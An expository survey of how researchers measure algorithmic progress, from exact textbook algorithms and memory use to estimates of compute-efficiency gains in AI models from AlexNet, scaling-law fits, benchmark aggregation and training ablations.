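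They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic time, where the worst case is the slowest input of a given size. In asymptotic notation, O(n²) means that for large inputs of size n, the number of steps is at most some constant times n². The notation drops constant factors and smaller terms, so 4n² steps and 0.5(n² + n) steps are both O(n²).

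### From step counts to yearly rates

The gain from replacing algorithm i with algorithm j is the ratio of the steps they need on a problem of size n:

Improvement = Operationsᵢ(n) / Operationsⱼ(n)

Spread over t years, it becomes a yearly rate:

Yearly improvement = (Operationsᵢ(n) / Operationsⱼ(n))^(1/t) − 1

In the maximum subarray problem, for example, the task is to take a list of positive and negative numbers, such as a shop's daily profits and losses, and find the run of consecutive entries with the largest total. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force solution that adds up every possible run from scratch, which takes O(n³) steps. He soon found an O(n²) method. The improvement is n³/n² = n, which is a thousandfold for a list of a thousand numbers and a millionfold for a list of a million.

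Michael Shamos then brought the time down to O(n log n), and in 1982 Jay Kadane found an O(n) method that goes through the list once. From the first algorithm to Kadane's, the gain at n = 1 million is a factor of a trillion. Averaged over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the gain is 93% a year, or 39% a year at n = 1,000. But all of the gain came in the first five years, and no further asymptotic gain is possible because any method has to read the whole list.

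Measured progress also depends heavily on the starting point. In this example, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 32 years to run the brute-force method on a list of a million numbers, so presumably nobody ever used it for that. Many algorithm families start with a brute-force method, so part of their measured progress is improvement over a program that was never a practical option.

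### Large gains in some families and almost none in others

Just under half the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The table gives the results for three problem sizes, with the yearly gains also converted to doubling times.

| Problem size | Median family's yearly gain | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
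|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 11.9 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5.0 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

The hardware comparison uses processor scores on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017. The draft puts that gain at about 50,000-fold, or roughly 32% a year, which is a doubling every two and a half years. Improvement in the median algorithm family overtakes the hardware gain only when the problem has about a trillion items.

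The algorithm families that improved fastest mostly went from exponential time, where adding one item multiplies the work, to polynomial time, where the work grows as a fixed power of the number of items. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, which a thief could try one by one, but a lock with 50 dials has 10⁵⁰, which is too many to try.

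One such family is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying a sequence of matrices (tables of numbers) that takes the fewest multiplications. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives an example with three matrices that measure 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4. Multiplying the first two first takes 432 multiplications, while multiplying the last two first takes 280. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole found a way to build the best order for the whole sequence from the best orders for its parts, which takes O(n³) steps, and within about a decade two other researchers had reduced that to O(n log n). For a million matrices, the ratio between the steps needed to try every order and the steps needed by the O(n log n) method has hundreds of thousands of digits. The yearly improvement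 rates for these families therefore show little more than that the problems were once impossible to solve at large sizes.

For less extreme algorithm families, the improvement can depend more on problem size than on anything else. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, the improvement is 15-fold for a hundred items and about four-million-fold for a hundred million.

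The results hardly depend on the exact list of families. The draft used 128 families instead of 113, and the shares that improved faster than hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%. But each family counts once, however many programs use it, so "43% of families" does not mean 43% of the world's computing.

### Rare steps and a slowdown after the 1970s

The 113 families had 163 improvements after their first algorithms, an average of 1.44 each. Progress on any one problem therefore usually came in one or two large steps, with long periods of no improvement, while hardware improved fairly smoothly.

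Improvements have also become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers started 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the existing ones. In the 2010s, they improved only 7%, according to Liu. Sherry and Thompson suggest this happened because some algorithms could not be improved further, the easy discoveries had already been made, or researchers had moved to approximate methods.

Liu tested the first explanation by looking for lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Sorting has a simple lower bound. Each comparison of two names has two possible outcomes, so at best it halves the number of orders still possible. A million names have 1,000,000! possible orders, and narrowing these to one takes about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort needs about 20 million, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

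Liu found that 64% of the families already had an asymptotically optimal algorithm and that another 15% were close. Some of these results rely on unproven conjectures. For the hardest problems, she assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. This means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Among the 82 families with polynomial running times, where less depends on that assumption, 50 had an optimal algorithm. Liu also cautions that textbook problems have had more attention than most, so other parts of computer science may have more room for improvement.

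Half of the algorithm families barely improved, but some of these had a near-optimal algorithm from the start, so their lack of improvement does not suggest that research failed.

The search for better approximate methods did not slow in the same way. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) finds that such methods have brought improvements on about 8–12% of problems in each decade since the 1970s. This is consistent with researchers having shifted from exact to approximate methods, though they may have done so because exact algorithms had stopped improving.

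A long period without improvement also does not prove that a problem is finished. The maximum flow problem is to find how much material can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. For decades researchers published a faster algorithm once or twice a year, but progress then slowed, and a 2010 result was the first improvement in ten years (Hardesty, 2010, *Fundamental algorithm gets first improvement in 10 years*). In 2022, researchers presented an algorithm that takes hardly longer than reading in the network. The computer scientist Daniel Spielman told Quanta Magazine that he had been inclined to believe no algorithm this good existed (*Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow*, 2022). Liu's list had given maximum flow a conditional lower bound proportional to n², well above the new algorithm's time. Either the conjecture behind that bound is false or,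 more likely, the bound applies to a different version of the problem.

### What the step counts leave out

Dropping constants could make progress look bigger than it was. A method that takes 1,000n steps beats one that takes n² steps only when n is above 1,000, so if new algorithms usually had larger constants, Sherry and Thompson's rates would be too high. Only 11% of the papers reported full step counts, so Sherry and Thompson worked out the rest where they could from pseudocode, which is an informal outline of a program. Counting sort, for example, is O(n), but its pseudocode loops over the data four times, so it takes 4n steps. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and the gains were nearly the same with constants as without.

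That is reassuring for those families but less so for the other 35%, because complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have large constants. Fast matrix multiplication is the known exception. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an asymptotically faster method in 1990, and others have since improved on it, but the constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation.

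By contrast, the focus on worst cases hides real progress. All known SAT algorithms take exponential time on their worst inputs, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as no effective gain, since large problems remain out of reach. By that standard SAT solving has not progressed, although Biere's team found that newer solvers finish many more real problems on the same computer. Sherry and Thompson also use the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of stops, as an example of a problem that is often infeasible with 100 stops. Li and colleagues cite an exact solution for 85,900 stops, although it took 136 years of processor time and analysis specific to that case.

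Sherry and Thompson also leave out approximate and heuristic methods, which accept a nearly optimal answer or follow rules of thumb without any guarantee. For the travelling salesman problem, one approximate algorithm takes O(n³) steps, always finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes. Li and colleagues looked for similar gains in 118 families and found substantial ones in about a fifth, but at any particular problem size and error tolerance they found no noticeable speed-up in 85–90% of the families.

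These exclusions matter most for machine learning. Tasks such as continuing a text or recognising a face have no mathematically exact answer, so they fall outside the 2021 count. Sherry and Thompson nevertheless suggest that algorithmic progress has been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are so large. They infer this from problems such as sorting and search, and did not measure the training of any neural networks. Ho and colleagues cite the study as background evidence that algorithms matter across computing and that their progress varies enormously. The study supports both points, but it can't provide a rate of algorithmic progress for AI.

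Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. Neural networks give approximate answers, and few textbook problems have approximate algorithms with proven guarantees. If those problems are representative, they argue, many functions that AI systems learn will also lack guarantees and may be less robust than the algorithms they replace. This is a reasonable concern about reliability, but a method without a guarantee can still be useful if it works well on ordinary inputs. Sixty of the 118 problem families had no approximate algorithms, but that is not always evidence that approximation fails. Some of these problems are yes-or-no questions, which have no nearly correct answer, and few researchers had tried to find approximate algorithms for others. The argument also concerns what a trained network can compute, not how quickly the compute needed for training falls.

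### Memory use

Processor speeds have grown much faster than memory speeds, so many programs spend much of their time waiting for data, which a count of steps does not include. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the working memory that algorithms need beyond their input and output. They covered more than 800 algorithms in 118 families. Only 14% of the original papers analysed memory requirements, so they had to work out most of them themselves.

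Nearly 80% of the families have had no asymptotic improvement in memory use since their first algorithm. In the rest, memory needs fell faster than the access speed of ordinary computer memory rose, though Rome and colleagues estimate that access speed has improved by only 3% a year since 2000. In most of these families, the improvement also outpaced the 24% yearly growth in memory capacity. However, an algorithm that needs less memory does not always fetch data less often, so these improvements do not translate directly into saved time.

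The small number of improvements is partly good news, because 84% of families already need working memory that grows no faster than their input. But in 17% of families no algorithm is best for both time and memory, and that share has grown by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. A single efficiency figure can't describe progress in these families, because programmers have to trade time against memory. Maximum subarray was briefly one of them, when Shamos's 1978 method was faster than its predecessor but needed slightly more memory. Kadane's algorithm then became the best on both counts.

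### Why competition records look smoother

Grace described progress in her six fields as "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) expected future gains from software, algorithms and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Both can be right because they concern different things.

A competition record tracks whole programs, which combine many methods and run on many test problems. A new technique may speed up some of those problems a thousandfold and leave others unchanged, so the average rises by much less. Progress is also steadier when a program has many separate parts. The 163 improvements in the textbook families, spread over about 80 years, come to roughly two a year, so a program that used all 113 families would have improved fairly steadily, even though each family rarely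 changed. If one component accounted for most of the gains, the program's record would again show steps, and some experiments suggest that a few innovations supplied most of the gains in language models.

The two kinds of record also count different improvements. If a developer makes a chess engine 10% faster, its rating rises slightly, but its asymptotic running time stays the same. Sherry and Thompson's method counts only large improvements, so their results were bound to look like steps. Long competition records, such as those for chess, also favour problems where progress is slow, because a contest loses its purpose once someone has solved the problem.

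Even a single algorithmic improvement can deliver its gains gradually. Merge sort's advantage over bubble sort grows with the length of the list, so a company that switches while it is small will gain more as it adds customers, without any new discovery. A smooth rise in measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence of a steady flow of new ideas, because one old idea applied to larger and larger problems can produce the same curve.

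## Estimates drawn from published AI models

Retraining hundreds of past AI models would cost far more than rerunning old solvers, so most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI rely on test scores and training details that developers have already published. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in scores came from more training compute and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. As in Grace's work on older programs, any error in the estimated contribution of compute carries over into the estimate for algorithms.

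### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The simplest method is to pick an old model's score and measure how little compute later models need to match it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They chose AlexNet, a 2012 model that set off a wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

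Hernandez and Brown trained models newer than AlexNet, mostly from publicly available code, and noted the point in training at which each first matched AlexNet's score. They calculated the compute used to reach that point by multiplying the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through the training set (epochs). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch. A 44-fold gain over seven years is a doubling about every 16 months, or 1.7× a year.

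The 44-fold figure depends on details of the training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained the last 0.3 points over the other 28. If its developers had stopped at 62, the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown made the later models' learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) fall more smoothly over time. This often raised a model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made no meaningful difference to its final accuracy.

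The choice of target matters even more, for reasons Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. But early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a very hard target, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress.

Rates also differ between tasks. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in the games Go and Dota and in machine translation. In English-to-French translation, they found that a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4× a year.

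Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, and the remaining factor of 25 matches the efficiency gain they had measured at AlexNet's level of performance by 2018. The estimate therefore assumes that efficiency gains on a small model carry over to experiments that use far more compute.

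### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its compute, size or training data grow. Researchers can add the publication year to such a formula and fit it to many models at once instead of picking one target score. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, starting from a set of 124 published models. Leaving out random noise, their formula is:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

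C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated α_year at 0.159 and α_compute at 0.154, so one year of better methods adds 0.159 to C. With unchanged methods, the same increase would require raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means multiplying compute by e^1.03, or 2.8. Better methods therefore halve compute needs about every eight months. Their headline figure is nine months, or 2.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear improvement in how efficiently models use data.

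Unlike Hernandez and Brown, they left out new versions of old models. Someone who rebuilds AlexNet today may benefit from better programming libraries without knowing it, which would make the original look more efficient than it was.

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. Their measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a test text. They collected more than 400 models with published results on texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. About 231 came with enough information, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. In their preferred version, the loss is:

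L = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and t the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The first term is the error caused by the model's limited size, and the second is the error caused by its limited training data.

One year of better methods shrinks the first term by a factor of e^p. A developer could get the same reduction without better methods by multiplying the number of parameters by e^(p/α). Parameter efficiency therefore doubles every (α/p) × ln 2 years, and data efficiency likewise doubles every (β/q) × ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of these two growth rates. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would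 double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of this formula by repeatedly fitting each to all the models but one and checking how well it predicted the omitted model. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), usually rounded to 3×.

The conference version of the paper by Ho and colleagues has a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Ho later reported almost the same range, 1.5× to 64× a year, in the Epoch AI essay, but called it a 95% interval. He said the range came from updated data and that a bug found in the code had little effect on the results.

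### What 22,000-fold progress means

If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved language models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, which combines the two, would have grown about 22-billion-fold. Counted in doublings, more than half of that growth came from physical compute.

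The total gain is far less certain than the yearly rate, because errors in the rate compound. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17-million-fold. Both doubling times are within the original 95% interval.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and would not expect to, since early researchers had no reason to use enormous amounts of compute on the methods of that time. So the 22,000-fold figure describes a comparison nobody has made. They warn against concluding that a developer could use modern methods to match a large old model with a tiny new one, because some techniques stop helping as models grow and others help only at large scale.

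They also considered formulas in which better methods change the exponents α and β, so that the gain depends on scale. These predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred formula, so the data are compatible with a constant rate but don't establish one. Training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the gains depend strongly on scale.

The share of credit that algorithms get for better scores depends on the order in which improvements are counted. In the SAT experiment, software accounted for either 111 or 41 of the 138 extra problems, depending on the order of the upgrades. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the credit over every possible order, which would give software 76 problems. With this method, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25–70% of the improvement in image recognition to algorithms in most comparisons. Ho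 and colleagues attribute only 5–40% of the improvement in language modelling to algorithms, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

The algorithms' share fell over time, and Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because developers increased their compute budgets so quickly. They found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress itself when they split their data at different years.

They also estimated the contribution of the transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models now use. They put its compute-equivalent gain at about 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of average progress. To see whether progress was as fast without it, they fitted the formula only to models that don't use it. The central estimate of the doubling time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency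 fell, so they could not tell from these data whether there had been any progress.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A model's loss on Wikipedia text says little about whether it can write software or solve mathematics problems. Benchmarks for those skills seldom last long, because new models reach nearly full marks within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model has one capability level, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

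expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible. If two models took different tests, their results can still be compared through other models that took both.

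To set the scale's zero point and unit, Ho, Denain and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A much harder benchmark would separate the two models more clearly.

Record-setting models gained about 0.55 units a year. To separate better methods from more compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a second formula:

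capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family contains four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.

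With k fixed, b for every other model is its capability minus the contribution of its compute. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Achieving the same increase through compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six a year.

A developer can set a capability record by spending heavily on a model with mediocre methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their capability. On that measure, efficiency rose about 9× a year, with estimates ranging from 3× to 40×.

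| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain among capability records (95% interval) | Yearly gain among records for b (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

The results depend heavily on k. If compute helps less, the estimate rises for two reasons: better methods must explain more of the progress, and it would take more compute to match their gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 results but found no strong reason to exclude them. The headline range of 1× to 50× a year comes from all three families, while the two older ones give 1× to 10×.

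They checked the results in two ways that don't require k. In one, they grouped models of similar capability and measured how quickly the lowest training compute in each group fell. The yearly reductions ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

For the second check, they took models within a factor of √2 of a given level of training compute and measured how quickly the best capability among them rose. Across 19 compute levels, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units a year is equivalent to using about 11 times more compute each year, which agrees well with the first check.

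The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because neighbouring compute groups overlap, so the same models appear in several of them, and some groups contain only three models. Chance differences between developers can also look like extremely fast progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider these checks less reliable than their main method, and had too little data to test whether progress was faster at larger scales.

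### Faster estimates for catching up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a higher estimate in December 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. He set thresholds every five points on the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the required compute fell.

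At the median threshold, compute requirements fell 16× a year for 2023–2025. Scher also calculated an average weighted toward the thresholds he considered better supported. It came to 57×, which is the source of the "60×" in the title. This average depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, where compute requirements fell 30,000× a year. Leaving out that threshold while keeping Scher's other weights reduces the average to about 25×, so the median is the better summary.

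The data also cover short periods. For each threshold of 30 points or more, the first and last record-setting models came out less than nine months apart, so the yearly rates extrapolate beyond the period Scher observed.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. But he chose both models partly because they were especially efficient for their time. The newer one also writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, so it costs more to run than the older model despite being smaller.

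Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that the method was unreliable. He suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the results because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average became 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong, but pointed out that removing two models had changed the average noticeably. He remained concerned about how widely the results varied, but still agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

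They also made forecasts for the same case. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training on about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 points with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a reduction of almost 13-fold. They therefore disagreed mostly about the method and what the index measures, and much less about future compute requirements.

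### Why the estimates differ

Catch-up progress, which Scher measures, can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others know what to aim for and may learn how it was done. They can also train their own models on the leading model's outputs, which is called distillation. In an early example cited in the Epoch AI essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to develop BERT.

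Scher includes distilled models on purpose, because developers who want to catch up can distill existing models unless the owners restrict access. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis to get closer to the relation between compute and capability at the frontier. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5×. This small difference doesn't show that distillation is unimportant, because developers often don't disclose it and some of the models left in the main analysis may have been distilled.

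The estimates also treat post-training differently. Ho's 2024 study leaves out this later stage of training, which includes teaching a model to reason step by step. Benchmark scores reflect the benefits of post-training, but the compute estimates for the same models mostly leave out the compute it used. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data, though Grok 4 is an exception. If developers shift more of their compute to post-training without publishing the amounts, estimates made this way will overstate efficiency gains.

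Reasoning models create a similar problem after training, because they score higher when they use more compute for each answer, and Scher used the scores from their most thorough setting. He argues that answers usually cost little, so what matters is whether a model can do a task at all. Shah replied that cost does matter for tasks with economic value. Scher's argument is stronger for a question such as whether a criminal could use a model to attack a computer system, while Shah's is stronger when estimating how much cheaper useful AI work has become.

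Better training data may account for a large part of the measured progress in all these studies. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less data because they learned more from each text or because the texts were better. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calculates that if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He doubts that differences in design could explain so large a gain, and suspects that much of it came from filtered and AI-generated training data. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on such data and still found very fast progress, so he isn't sure that data quality explains the rest of the gain.

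Estimates of how soon a smaller company could copy today's best model don't depend on whether the savings come from data or algorithms. The distinction matters more for forecasts of new abilities, because the developer of the strongest model can't get training data from a stronger one.

### When better-funded developers also have better methods

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the 2024 study of language models assumes that all models published at the same time use equally good methods. Some developers have better methods than others, and this may affect how much compute they choose to use, which would bias the study's estimate of how much compute helps. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low if developers with better methods use more compute, and too high if they use less.

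An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that efficiency triples every year, the compute used for a typical model grows fivefold, and at any given time, developers with ten times as much compute have methods three times as efficient. Their models perform as if they had 30 times the compute, but a researcher who can't see the difference in methods will attribute the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute. Compute then looks more useful than it is, so its growth seems to explain most of the progress over time. The estimated gain from better methods falls from 3× a year to about 1.25×. If the developers with ten times the compute instead had methods only a third as efficient, the estimate would rise to about 35×.

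Either pattern is plausible. A leading company may have both the best researchers and the most chips, while a latecomer may spend heavily to make up for weaker methods, as Shah suggested for Grok 3. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own work and says the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than he estimated. Taken literally, a ninefold slowdown would lengthen a doubling time of eight months to six years.

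The LLaMA comparison partly addresses the link between compute and better methods, because all the models in a family share the same methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from all models together. When they ignored release dates, compute appeared more useful and the yearly gain among capability records fell to 2.7×. When they fitted compute and release date together, the gain rose to 20×. The estimate can therefore change more than sevenfold depending on how a researcher handles this link.

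But Scher objects that the whole estimate depends on the families, which contain only 12 models, all from one company. His own method avoids this bias because it doesn't estimate the benefit of compute, but it can skip that estimate only because it measures catch-up and doesn't address the frontier question.

### Missing compute figures and flattering scores

Many leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use, and a missing model can change a trend considerably. Scher thinks that OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but he had no reliable figure for o1's compute. Including o1 would have lowered the starting point and made the later fall in compute less steep. Shah usually expects such gaps to make estimates too low, but agreed that they are a problem when they cause a trend to start with an inefficient model like Grok 3.

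Errors in the available compute figures also matter, especially for Scher's method. He looks for the model with the lowest compute at each threshold, so he can easily pick the wrong one if its compute is underestimated. An early version of his analysis gave an estimate of about 200× a year until he corrected the compute figures for a few models.

Shah also noted that the scores could be misleading because developers may tune newer models to popular benchmarks, and test questions may end up in training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of tuning by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that leading companies advertise with estimates from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the advertised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, a difference small enough to be due to chance.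 This suggests that tuning to advertised benchmarks explains little of the measured progress, though benchmarks in general may still overstate how useful newer models are.

Ho's main reply to these objections is that different methods all give a gain of several times a year. He also cites a separate statistical estimate of 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and a comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, since many of them use Epoch AI's compute figures and similar benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-3 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a trend fitted across many developers, though it covers only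 one test.

In February 2026, Ho put the overall rate of algorithmic progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is a judgement based on existing studies, and it includes post-training, which none of them fully measures. It is a better starting point for recent models than the older 3×, which covers only pre-training up to 2023. A forecaster who multiplies it by the growth in physical compute should still allow for a much lower rate at the frontier, because part of the measured gain comes from copying stronger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives another reason for caution, with an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing in that example, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became.

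The table converts all estimates to yearly efficiency gains.

| Estimate | Period | Quantity measured | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute needed to match AlexNet | 1.7× | No interval; total gain 30× or 44× depending on AlexNet's training length |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | From 2012 | Compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
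| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute needed for a given loss | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, capability records | From 2023 | Compute needed for a given capability, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× across LLaMA families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, records for b | From 2023 | The same, for the models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |
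| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | From 2023 | Lowest compute among models of similar capability | About 10× (median) | 2–400× across groups |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including distillation and gains from post-training | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | Overall judgement 20×, 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI essay | Recent years, as of 2026 | Judgement for all training, including post-training | About 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

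## Training experiments that test individual innovations

Trends fitted to published models show how fast compute requirements fell, but not which inventions were responsible. To find that out, researchers have to train models with and without a given invention. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised) to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023.

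The researchers ran two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, they took a modern model, replaced one component with an older one, retrained it and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they trained several designs at many sizes and compared how quickly each design's loss fell as compute increased. Scaling experiments can detect whether a gain changes with scale, whereas an ablation measures the gain at only one scale.

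The most important comparison is between the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the Transformer. The LSTM, which was the leading network design for language until about 2017, processes text one token at a time and passes a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens to the next step. The Transformer processes all the tokens in parallel and uses a mechanism called attention to draw information directly from any earlier token.

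### Single changes and their combined effect

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They adjusted the learning rate for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87× |
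| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. The papers that introduced such methods usually claimed larger gains than Gundlach's team or other later researchers found.

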